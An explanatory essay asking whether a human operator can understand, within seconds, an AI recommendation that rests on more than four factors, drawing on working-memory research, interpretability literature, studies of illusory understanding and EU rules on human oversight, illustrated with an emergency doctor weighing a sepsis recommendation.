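# Can a human operator understand an AI recommendation in real time when it depends on more than four factors?

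## What is claimed when four factors is called the limit?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight of automated decision-making as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In one common arrangement, the system recommends an action and a person accepts or refuses it. The four-factor claim is an objection to relying on this arrangement when time is short. The claim is that a person with seconds or minutes to answer can approve a recommendation that depends on more than about four factors but cannot understand it, because human working memory holds only about four things at once.

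Suppose an emergency doctor is treating a man who has a fever and has become confused. A monitoring system recommends that she treat him for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and move him to intensive care. The recommendation depends on eight inputs: his age, temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, white-cell count, blood lactate, and whether he takes beta blockers, which slow the heart. One intensive-care bed is free, staff on another ward want it, and she has thirty seconds to answer. She can press "accept" in one second, but she may not be able to work out in the remaining time why the system recommends the move or whether it would still do so if, for example, the lactate reading were wrong.

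Each of the eight inputs is a factor, meaning one input that can change what the system recommends. The doctor is the operator, the person who must accept, change or refuse the recommendation. She works in real time because she must answer while the situation is still unfolding, usually within seconds or a few minutes. *Explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), by the computer scientist Tim Miller, gives air traffic controllers a hard deadline of three to five minutes to prevent a conflict between two flights, which also counts as real time.

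*The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (Uittenhove and Vergauwe, 2019) describes working memory as the ability to keep a small amount of information highly accessible for a short time. The doctor uses it when she keeps the blood pressure in mind while reading the lactate level. Psychologists often count its contents in chunks. A chunk is several pieces of information that a person has learned to treat as one. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are hard to remember one by one but easy to remember as CIA, FBI, NSA. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) uses the example of a chess master who looks at a board of 32 pieces and sees familiar configurations, each of which is one chunk.

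Factors and chunks are different units. The system determines how many factors a recommendation depends on, but operators may group those factors into different numbers of chunks. An experienced doctor may recognise fever, a fast pulse and fast breathing as a single pattern, sepsis, while a student reads three separate numbers.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

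1. To understand a recommendation, an operator must consider its factors together.
2. A person can consider only about four things together.
3. Real time leaves the operator no room to work through the factors in turn.
4. Therefore, when a recommendation rests on more than four factors, the operator approves it without understanding it.

The reason to believe premise 1 is that the meaning of one factor can depend on another. A pulse of 85 looks reassuring in a man with a fever, but much less so if he takes beta blockers, because the drug may be holding down a pulse that would otherwise race. The doctor cannot see this from either factor alone. Four factors form six pairs and eight form 28, and any of those pairs might interact in this way. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) sets a similarly high standard for what she calls fully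 transparent models: people understand how all the variables relate to each other jointly. But some systems simply add up points, and the doctor might be able to go through those one factor at a time. So premise 1 depends on whether a recommendation with five factors requires a person to hold five things in mind.

Premise 2 comes from laboratory experiments in psychology. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller (a different Miller) put the capacity of immediate memory at about seven chunks. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued for a figure closer to four. According to *The Keyhole Effect*, his figure applies when experimenters control for rehearsal and for support from long-term memory. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* gives Cowan's range as four plus or minus one, again with grouping and long-term memory kept to a minimum. Researchers have not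 settled the number. The subtitle of *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* is a question about whether the magical number is four, seven, or depends on what one is counting. Anyone who argues for a limit of four therefore needs to explain where that number comes from and how firm it is.

The argument depends on premise 3, because a doctor with enough time could consider the factors two at a time and write down what she found. Tim Miller offers some support for the premise. He reports that air traffic controllers often need longer to understand why a system recommends something than to make the decision themselves, but he cites no measurement. To test the premise, researchers have to find out what changes when people must decide in real time. They also have to study how experienced people decide when many factors bear on a case, because an expert may never go through the factors one by one.

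Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion's limit of four factors does not follow from premise 2. Premise 2 is about things a person holds in mind, and the conclusion is about inputs to a system. The argument also needs the premise that each factor takes up one place in working memory. The practised doctor is a counterexample to that premise if she really sees three of the readings as one picture. Her eight factors would then take up six places, and two more groupings could reduce that to four. A single factor, such as "blood pressure compared with this morning's", may well take up more than one place.

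The conclusion also depends on what "understanding" means. If the doctor understands a recommendation whenever she agrees with it for a sensible reason, she can do so using two factors and ignoring the other six. Anyone testing the conclusion must therefore first define the difference between understanding a recommendation and approving it. A study could then give participants models with more and fewer factors and check whether participants notice when the recommendation they approve is wrong. The results would bear on the conclusion whether or not the premises hold. Even if the conclusion holds for an ordinary display, a better one might present a many-factor recommendation so that the doctor understands it in time.

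### Who has argued in this way

Nobody seems to have published the claim in terms of "more than four factors". It combines a psychological finding about how much people can hold in mind or relate at once with the worry that human oversight is a formality for the person who signs off. Most writers who make a similar claim contribute one of these parts themselves and either borrow the other or leave it out.

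In *New insights into human intelligence* (1998), a University of Queensland news item about his research, the psychologist Graeme Halford said that people can generally recognise relations between only four variables in parallel. This is an early statement of the first half of the claim, and it does not concern AI. His group's experiment on this limit came later, in 2005. Halford described operators who have all the knowledge and skill a task requires but still run into difficulty because they must integrate so much information in a single decision. The item names ambulance dispatch, air traffic control and fire fighting as fields where the findings could apply. Halford counted variables in a relation, which are much closer to factors than chunks are, so he is a better authority than Cowan for the four-factor claim.

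Tim Miller sets the limit for AI decisions at five to seven variables rather than four. He writes that considering more than that is too demanding for working memory when a person looks for the reason behind a particular decision. He cites a 2010 article by Cowan whose title contains the words "The Magical Mystery Four", so his number is larger than his source's, and he counts variables where Cowan counts chunks. He also writes that a person overseeing an automated system has to understand why a decision is wrong in order to overrule it, and he doubts that people can often do so without an explanation when the system weighs thousands of variables.

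An explanation short enough to absorb can mislead by what it leaves out, which Miller illustrates with an invented case. A controller receives an alert that two flights will pass too close in four minutes. The explanation gives their speeds, their altitudes of 14,200 and 14,550 metres, and a predicted separation of 350 metres vertically and 3 kilometres horizontally. The controller judges 350 metres to be enough and dismisses the alert. Ninety seconds later a second alert gives the vertical separation as 230 metres. The lower aircraft had been climbing, and the first explanation had left that out to stay brief. Miller calls the scenario a strawman, since no real system would omit a climb, but he argues that a brief explanation has to omit something and that people tend to ignore factors they cannot see. An operator can therefore fail to understand a many-factor recommendation because she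 receives more factors than she can relate, or because she receives too few to know what the system did.

Researchers who build interpretable models have mostly kept to George Miller's older limit of seven plus or minus two. Rudin writes that humans can handle at most that many "cognitive entities" at once, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the figure. They conclude that designers should prefer models with few variables where the data allow it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in the US justice system to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors, and in her account a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. Where a simpler model is as accurate, a recommendation that depends on many factors is avoidable.

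*Fairer Software Made Easier (using "Keys")* (2021) puts short-term memory at perhaps four to seven items and describes expertise as a large store of tiny rules in long-term memory, each of the form "when you see this, do that". Drawing on earlier work, it argues that emergency doctors, soldiers on guard and stockbrokers can understand models built from such rules quickly enough to act on them. This challenges the idea that a limit on short-term memory implies a limit on factors, because a person who has learned the rules beforehand needs little short-term memory to apply them.

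The nearest match to the four-factor claim is in Conklin, Gao and North (2026). *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* considers a submarine crew member who runs the combat control system and, in their concept, also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. An AI system flags anomalies and produces step-by-step justifications, called reasoning traces, for the crew member to review. The paper puts working memory at about four chunks when people cannot rehearse, and infers that an overloaded operator cannot evaluate what the system shows. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the operator's load from the state of the boat (depth, nearby vessels, recent manoeuvres) and, when load is high, showing one highlighted step of a trace instead of the whole chain. Their argument includes the number four, real time and approval without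 reasoning, but not the number of factors behind an alert. They present a design whose main empirical assumption is that these readings predict how well people review, and they describe that assumption as a hypothesis still to test.

Other writers on oversight reach much the same conclusion without relying on a number. The philosopher Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, reports the argument that militaries use AI for its speed and for patterns that people cannot recognise, which makes meaningful human oversight of it doubtful from the start. She also worries that developers test a weapon system together with its operators and keep adjusting what the operators see until they go along with the right outcome. This leaves it unclear how much control the operators exert, however much time and explanation they get. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final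 say over AI*, an opinion piece in The Straits Times, raises the concern that militaries now compress the path from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes or seconds. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* for dropping the phrase "human in the loop" and objects that it sets no qualitative threshold for how involved the human must be.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) come closer to the psychology in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which discusses AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and occasionally stop to ask for permission. The person who approves must judge each step as an expert would, foresee unintended results, and keep track of the agent's plan, goals, current state and past actions. They conclude that current interfaces do not support the load this places on working memory, but they do not say how many items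 are too many. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### A sharp break or a gradual decline

People who call four factors the limit may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that a doctor can understand a recommendation that depends on four factors, but can no longer understand it as a whole when a fifth is added. The weak claim is that understanding declines as the number of factors grows, with no sudden drop after four.

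Conklin and colleagues lean towards the strong version when they write that exceeding the bound "collapses processing rather than slowing it". They support this claim with earlier work on memory and learning and report no experiment of their own. In *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*, the usability writer Nielsen advises interface designers to "Design for 4", though he describes the limit as about four chunks for most adults under most conditions.

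More sources make the weak version of the claim. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) predicts that people make more errors when applying a machine-learned rule exceeds their working memory, but it doesn't say how many factors that takes. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) treats explanations with more features as less comprehensible and conjectures that people will like them less as the number of features grows large. That conjecture is about preference and only indirectly about understanding. Even the general claim that more factors make a model harder to understand has exceptions, since *Interpretable Machine Learning* warns that a sparser model is not always more interpretable.

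If researchers tested people on recommendations with two, three, four, five and six factors, the strong version predicts good scores up to four and a sharp drop at five, while the weak version predicts a steady fall. Group averages can hide this difference because working memory capacity varies widely between individuals, as the psychologist Edward Awh reported at a workshop of the US National Academies. If one doctor's limit is three and another's is five, the average over a hundred doctors will fall gradually even though each doctor's scores drop sharply. Refuting the strong version would therefore require results for each person.

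A hospital that believed the strong version could use it to justify a rule against thirty-second approvals for recommendations with more than four factors. The weak version gives no cutoff, so the hospital would have to decide for itself how much understanding is enough. DiNapoli finds that the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't set that threshold either.

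## What is the difference between understanding a recommendation and approving it?

Approving a recommendation is an act, while understanding it is an ability. The emergency doctor approves the move to intensive care by pressing "accept", whether she does so because she sees why the patient should be moved or because another patient is calling her. She either understands the recommendation or doesn't before she presses anything, and someone else can find out which by asking her questions.

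Approving a recommendation can involve very little, as Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) show in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They classify arrangements of people and machines using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a procedure can compute. In "trivial monitoring", a person can only let the machine continue or stop it, and can't change what it would output. In an "endpoint action", she makes one real choice at the end. In an "involved interaction", she gives the machine input repeatedly along the way. Their example is a car's route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or let her help plan the journey from the start. The doctor's screen, with one recommendation and two buttons, is trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues still think the power to stop a machine matters a great deal for safety,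 but a person can have that power without knowing why the machine does what it does.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) calls oversight effective when the overseer can detect wrong outputs and intervene. It adopts four requirements from earlier work. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted or drunk, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. The two buttons give the doctor only the means to intervene.

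### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills, whose account appears at length in her article "Understanding Why", treats understanding why something is so as a cluster of abilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists six, each of which she takes to be necessary. For the doctor they would be the abilities to:

- follow a colleague's explanation of why the system recommends intensive care;
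- give that explanation in her own words;
- conclude from the man's readings that the system will recommend intensive care;
- conclude from somewhat different readings what the system will recommend instead;
- pick out the readings responsible when she hears only the recommendation;
- pick out the readings that would be responsible for a different recommendation.

Someone who has memorised an explanation can fail most of these. A porter who reads "lactate, breathing rate, pulse" off the screen can repeat the reasons to the man's family, but he cannot tell them what would happen if the lactate reading were wrong. This kind of question is central to the philosopher Stephen Grimm's account, in which grasping how the parts of something are related means being able to work out how a change in one part would or would not affect the rest.

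Hills accepts that people can have these abilities to different degrees, which fits the weak version of the four-factor claim better than the strong one.

Two objections to this account matter little for a test of operators. Christoph Kelp imagines an all-knowing being who understands everything but never draws an inference or makes a prediction, which would mean that understanding does not require using such abilities. But no operator is all-knowing. Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, accepts that the abilities belong to understanding but argues that they are the kind found in ordinary knowledge of facts, not a practical skill like riding a bicycle. An examiner can ask the doctor what a different lactate reading would change without first settling whether her answer counts as skill or knowledge.

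The doctor may, however, understand why the man needs intensive care without understanding why the system recommends it. She may have based her conclusion on his confusion, which is not one of the system's eight factors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) accounts for this difference in an experiment on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that writes text. Because users who can solve a problem themselves can check the AI's answer without its explanation, participants first rated how familiar each problem was, and those who claimed to know the answer immediately had to give it before they saw the AI's. A doctor who agrees with the system for her own reasons has good grounds to approve its recommendation, but that agreement won't help her when she and the system disagree.

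An explanation also has to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who believes that an arsonist burned down his house when the real cause was faulty wiring. He does not understand why his house burned down, even if his story is coherent. Wayne Riggs calls a coherent picture that may be false "intelligibility", and Grimm calls it "subjective understanding". *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction for designers. An explanation is meaningful if its intended reader understands it, and accurate if it correctly reflects how the system produced the output. If the doctor reads that fever drove the recommendation when lactate did, the explanation can be meaningful to her, but it is inaccurate, and she will be wrong about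 why the system made the recommendation.

A simplified explanation need not create false beliefs. Scientists use the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas, but Pritchard argues that they need not believe anything false, because they know it is an idealisation. Similarly, a doctor who sees only three of the eight factors on a screen need not be misled if they know that five are left out.

Computer scientists have mostly used a stricter, more mechanical standard. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. In his strictest sense, which he calls "simulatability", a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. To understand it fully, she should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Simulatability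 can be measured by the size of the whole model or by the amount of calculation needed for one result, and the two can differ greatly. For example, a decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer, and a tree that uses only ten questions for each patient can contain more than a thousand in total. A doctor might follow the ten that apply to one patient and know nothing about the others.

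Nobody has defined how long a "reasonable" time is. Lipton calls the word subjective, but says that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no standard procedure exists for measuring simulatability. One earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a model's output, while the paper's own survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests that a person with normal cognition can simulate a linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs) with at most two variables, or a decision tree two questions deep. That limit is well below four, but it is a proposal, not a measurement. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still restrict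 the depth of their decision trees to keep them simulatable.

A person can step through a calculation without having the abilities on Hills's list. A student with a calculator can add up a score correctly and never notice which reading decided the result. Conversely, a doctor may know that the man's lactate was decisive without doing the whole sum. A weight can also mislead someone who reads it correctly. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may associate vaccination with higher or lower risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

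### Four things an operator might understand

A person who says she understands a recommendation might mean that she understands what the system recommends, why it recommends it in this case, how the system works in general, or when it is reliable. Each kind of understanding needs a different test. Suppose the hospital's system scores patients with points and recommends intensive care at 8 points or more. The rules below are invented for illustration and are not medical guidance.

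| Factor | This patient | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 72 | 1 point from 70 | 1 |
| Temperature | 39.1 °C | 1 point above 38.5 °C | 1 |
| Heart rate | 85 | 2 points above 100, or above 80 for patients on beta blockers | 2 |
| Beta blockers | yes | no points, but a lower limit for heart rate | 0 |
| Breathing rate | 26 | 2 points above 22 | 2 |
| Blood pressure (upper value) | 110 | 2 points below 100 | 0 |
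| White-cell count | 14 | 1 point above 12 | 1 |
| Lactate | 3.1 | 2 points above 2 | 2 |

The man scores 9. His decision margin, the distance between his score and the threshold at which the recommendation would change, is one point.

We can test whether the doctor understands what the system recommends by asking her what will happen if she presses "accept". Staff will start treating the man for sepsis and move him into the only free intensive-care bed, so the patient on the other ward will not get it. If she thinks she is approving only the treatment, she has misunderstood. This is the easiest test to pass, and passing it can lead her to overestimate how well she understands the system. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who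 asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

Two tests show whether she understands why the system recommends the move in this case. In a counterfactual test, she predicts whether the recommendation would change if an input changed. With a normal lactate the man would score 7 and the system would not recommend intensive care, but with a normal white-cell count he would score 8 and the system would still recommend it. If he did not take beta blockers, his pulse of 85 would earn no points and he would again score 7. In a verification test, she checks an output against the stated reasons. If the screen gave "low blood pressure and high lactate" as the reasons, she should object that a blood pressure of 110 earned no points. Researchers also give counterfactual tests to users of language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026)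 tested 28 student volunteers, only two of whom reported in-depth knowledge of explainable AI.

A simulation test checks whether a doctor understands how the system works in general by having her predict its output for a new patient. The patient might be a 45-year-old woman who takes no beta blockers and has a temperature of 39 °C, a pulse of 110, a breathing rate of 24, a blood pressure of 95, a white-cell count of 11 and a lactate of 1.5. She looks very ill, so a doctor going by general impression would predict that the system recommends intensive care. However, the system gives the patient 7 points and does not recommend it.

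Knowing the system's rules is not enough for the doctor to know when it is reliable. Lactate and breathing rate can both rise after an epileptic seizure in someone with no infection, and the system would still count them. To test whether she can recognize such errors, an examiner could give her the records of past patients, without their outcomes, and ask her to pick out those for whom the recommendation was wrong. Lipton describes a model that shows why a simulation test cannot replace this one. It predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. In the data they did die less often, but only because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A doctor could follow every step of such a model and predict its output each time, yet still rely on it to withhold care from the patients who needed it most.

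People who oversee an AI system seem to want the more general kinds of understanding. Faas and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Each group first had 20 minutes to check the points a language model had awarded to 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred using the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it should not have given. Afterwards, they asked to understand what the AI could do and how it made its decisions.

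The doctor can learn how the system works and when it is reliable during training, months before the man arrives, but she can't learn what it recommends for him, or why, until his readings are on the screen. The four-factor claim is therefore most plausible if it is about understanding why the system made a particular recommendation, and a fair test of it has to impose the same thirty-second limit she faces.

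### Why the feeling of understanding is poor evidence

An examiner can't rely on asking the doctor whether she understands, because people are bad at judging their own understanding. In one form of this error, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding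 again. Their ratings fell after they wrote their explanations. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in children, and in experts as well as novices.

One cause Rozenblit and Keil proposed is that people who can name the parts of a thing tend to assume they know how the parts work together. A doctor who can name all eight factors on her screen is open to the same mistake. She also has no clear sign that her understanding is complete, whereas someone trying to remember a capital city knows when they have finished.

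In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people who read AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on a fictional loan platform and saw 16 loan requests, each with a prediction of whether the borrower would miss a payment. The researchers observed 40 participants in person, then repeated the study online with 107 paid participants. The model, a random forest of a hundred decision trees that vote on the answer, used seven factors. On-screen shading showed how much each factor had contributed to each prediction. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it.

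The explanations themselves could encourage the illusion. They used Shapley values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the factors, giving each factor a single number. Those numbers don't show how the factors affect one another. A participant who sees a poor credit history raise the risk in several cases may conclude that it always does. Participants saw 16 of 384 possible borrowers (five of the seven factors had two possible values, one had three and one had four). Chromik and colleagues tested only this seven-factor model, with people who knew little about AI, so their result cannot show whether the illusion grows with the number of factors or whether a trained operator would share it.

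A falling rating is also weaker evidence than it seems. Meyers et al. (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that people lower their ratings even after trying to explain something unrelated. If so, the drop may come from a general loss of confidence rather than from finding a particular gap. The drop would still show that the first rating was unreliable, but it gives no reason to think the second is accurate.

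Other studies compare people's ratings of their own understanding of a model with their test results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, includes one in which white-box explanations, which show a model's inner workings, improved tested understanding without significantly changing self-rated understanding. *Better Together?* (2024) reports earlier findings in which people did better on the test but rated themselves lower. Its own participants mostly gave the same rating before and after they saw explanations, yet said in conversation that they now understood more. The paper suggests that the explanations showed participants gaps they hadn't known about, and that participants closed some of these but remained aware of the rest. Self-ratings can therefore be too low as well as too high.

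This limits what we can conclude from *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which gave 128 people charts that explain a model's predictions, with and without an explanation written by a language model. With the written explanation, people rated their understanding about 0.35 points higher and their trust about 0.26 points higher. Both figures are self-ratings, so they would be the same if participants only felt that they understood.

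Explanations can also mislead people about a system's limits. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested this with a system that answers questions about pictures. Participants always saw the picture in full colour and were not told that the system sometimes received it in greyscale. They then judged the system's abilities, including whether it could recognise colours. The explanations did not help them notice when it couldn't. Participants thought the system was more competent when it gave explanations, whether or not it could see colour.

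### When it is reasonable to approve without understanding

Doctors act every day on results they could not explain. The man's lactate reading came from an analyser, and the doctor may not know how it turns blood into a number. She is not careless to trust it, because laboratories have checked such machines against samples with known contents. If the hospital has checked the recommendation system just as carefully, it is hard to see why she should have to understand its reasons before she approves a recommendation.

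Lipton concedes that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then accuracy is enough and interpretability has no purpose. Phillips and colleagues, in a report on explainable AI, accept that some AI systems may need no explanations. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that laypeople's explanations of the world are coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists' may not be so different. Science still works, he argues, because scientists have learned to draw on understanding that they don't each have. Most of medicine would have to stop if people could act only on what they can explain.

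Requiring operators to understand a recommendation before they approve it could even make decisions worse. Suppose a system is right about 95 patients in 100, and wrongly accepting a recommendation is as harmful as wrongly refusing one. A doctor who accepts everything makes five mistakes. Each refusal prevents a mistake if the system was wrong and adds one if it was right, so refusing helps overall only if the system was wrong in more than half of the cases she refuses. Because the system is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, whatever makes her refuse must be more than 19 times as likely when a recommendation is wrong as when it is right. Unease about a half-understood explanation is unlikely to be that reliable a sign of error, so refusing because of it would probably do more harm than good.

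A track record is an average, so the doctor cannot tell from it whether her patient is an exception. If 10 patients in 100 take beta blockers, a system that is right about 59 per cent of them and 99 per cent of the others is right about 95 per cent overall. Her patient takes them, so the chance that the system is wrong about him is 41 per cent. A sign that is only one and a half times as common with wrong recommendations as with right ones would raise that chance above 50 per cent, which is reason enough to refuse. Lipton makes the general point that we may care about which cases a model gets right as well as how many. If it makes mistakes only where people do too, we expect to lose nothing by handing over control, but if it makes mistakes on cases that people get right, human supervision may always be worth having.

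Despite this reply, the comparison with the analyser partly holds. Laboratory staff know many of the conditions under which an analyser fails, such as when a blood sample has stood too long, and they repeat a test when a result looks odd. So somebody knows when the reading is reliable, and the same kind of knowledge about an AI system could justify a doctor in approving its recommendation without understanding why the system made it. Phillips and colleagues would build some of this knowledge into the system. Under their principle of "knowledge limits", a system should identify cases that it was not designed for or cannot answer reliably, such as a picture of an apple given to software that classifies birds.

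But it gets harder to know when a system is reliable as the number of factors grows. Eight factors with only two values each make 256 combinations. A hospital with records of 1,000 patients has an average of about four per combination, and probably none for many of them. If a patient's combination is rare, the hospital's records can't show whether he is an exception. The doctor then has to look at what drove the recommendation and ask whether anything about the patient makes one of those readings misleading. If she knows that his pulse counts as high only because he takes beta blockers, and he tells her that he stopped taking them a month ago, she has a specific reason to refuse, which even a high accuracy rate couldn't give her.

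### What European law asks of the operator

Two EU laws deal directly with the person who approves a recommendation. One is the AI Act, whose Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in areas such as employment, credit and emergency care. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and decide to disregard, override or stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against available evidence or to miss what it fails to flag. The Act requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

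The duty to make the system's capacities and limitations understandable mostly concerns when the system is reliable. Correct interpretation of the output covers what the system recommends, and a court might read it to cover some of the reasons. Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible, but it does not state that an operator must understand why the system recommends something in a particular case before she approves it, and it sets no minimum time for her to think. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

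Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises, but under the first two a person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. EU data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve everything the system recommends. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender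 draws strongly on it.

The guidelines' phrase "all the relevant data" is closer to the four-factor claim than anything in Article 14. Taken literally, it would require the doctor to consider all eight readings in her thirty seconds. She would satisfy the guidelines if she went through the readings and made up her own mind, even if she didn't understand how the system weighed them. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, goes a little further in its guidance on AI. It expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, and warns that they may be unable to do this meaningfully if the system's output is hard to interpret.

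Chiodo and colleagues object that both articles take a simplistic view of human involvement and do not distinguish a person who can only stop a machine from one who works through the decision with it. They fear that the overseer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame while a faulty system stays in use. They also find that the obvious remedy, letting people see more of the machine's reasoning, makes it harder to say who was responsible for the result.

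When EU law requires reasons, it does so mainly for the benefit of the person affected, as US credit law does for rejected applicants. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions, and Article 86 of the AI Act lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask for an explanation of the AI system's role. The hospital could prepare such an explanation days later, with help from people who never saw the patient, and give him reasons that the doctor did not have when she pressed "accept".

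## Where does the number four come from, and how firm is it?

Psychologists arrived at the number four in two ways. Some, like Cowan, counted how many chunks people can keep in mind for a few seconds, and others, like Halford, counted how many variables people can relate to one another at once. The second count matters more for the doctor, because she can look up the lactate level on her screen but still has to work out how it relates to the other seven readings.

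### From seven chunks to four

George Miller's figure of seven came largely from tests of immediate memory, in which participants typically hear a list of digits, letters or words and repeat it in order. Most adults manage roughly seven items, and the kind of item makes less difference than one might expect. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) point out in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* that this is odd, because items can carry very different amounts of information. A word that picks out one of two equally likely animals conveys one bit, and one that picks out one of 32 conveys five, yet each word takes up one chunk. The limit seems to apply to the number of these independent units, however much information each contains.

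In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) reviews a wide range of experiments and puts the real limit of short-term memory at three to five chunks. He describes Miller's earlier figure of seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device.

The estimate fell because people who remember seven digits have usually made the task easier, for example by repeating the digits under their breath (rehearsal) or by grouping them like a phone number, so that seven digits form only a few chunks. In 1975 Donald Broadbent found that people tend to recall items from long-term memory in groups of about three. He suggested that Miller's seven might be the combined output of two systems, each with room for three or four items.

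To measure the limit without this help, experimenters have to prevent both rehearsal and grouping, for example by having participants repeat an irrelevant word throughout the task or by showing them many items too briefly to group. Estimates from such experiments cluster around four. Halford and colleagues cite a 1984 study of visual scanning in which people most often processed four items at once, with a range of three to five. They also cite their own 1988 estimate that a person can think about four or five items at a time.

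Cowan suggests that people reach seven by combining the focus of attention, which holds only a limited number of chunks, with other kinds of storage, which work without attention but soon lose information. The doctor can also mutter the readings to herself, group them and look at the screen again. Cowan's four therefore describes what she can attend to at one moment, and she can probably keep more available over thirty seconds.

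Other psychologists get different numbers from different tasks. Rensink, in *Four-sight in Hindsight*, a commentary on Cowan's article, reports that experiments on noticing changes in a display give an estimate of four items when people look for a change but only one when they look for the absence of a change. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* compares Cowan's model with a rival by Juan Pascual-Leone, which sets the limit at seven units. The two figures may differ because the experiments behind the higher one gave people longer to look, but in three of the paper's five experiments, participants had the same estimated capacity after long and brief presentations. The other possible reason is that some of the seven units go to the mental operations a person performs rather than to the things she performs them on.

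In *Dispelling the magic*, Taatgen objects to treating four as an explanation. He accepts that people can hold only a few unrelated things in mind, but thinks a theory of memory should explain how that limit arises from the interaction between a person's mind and their surroundings. If he is right, the limit may differ between settings, so Cowan's laboratory number would need to be checked before anyone applied it to a hospital ward.

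### Counting variables instead of chunks

Halford and colleagues proposed a different measure. They argued that the difficulty of thinking depends on relational complexity, the number of variables a person must consider together to grasp a relation. They illustrate it with the choice of a restaurant:

- With two variables, the choice depends on money alone. Each amount of money goes with a particular restaurant.
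- With three variables, the importance of the occasion matters as well, and it matters more when money is plentiful. Nobody can say what importance does to the choice without knowing how much money there is.
- With four variables, hunger also matters, because it makes people spend freely unless they are really poor. The effect of hunger depends on money, so a person has to consider money, importance, hunger and restaurant together.

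The restaurant is one of the variables, so a choice that depends on three interacting factors is a relation among four variables. If people can relate only four variables, and an AI's recommendation counts as one of them, the limit would be three factors.

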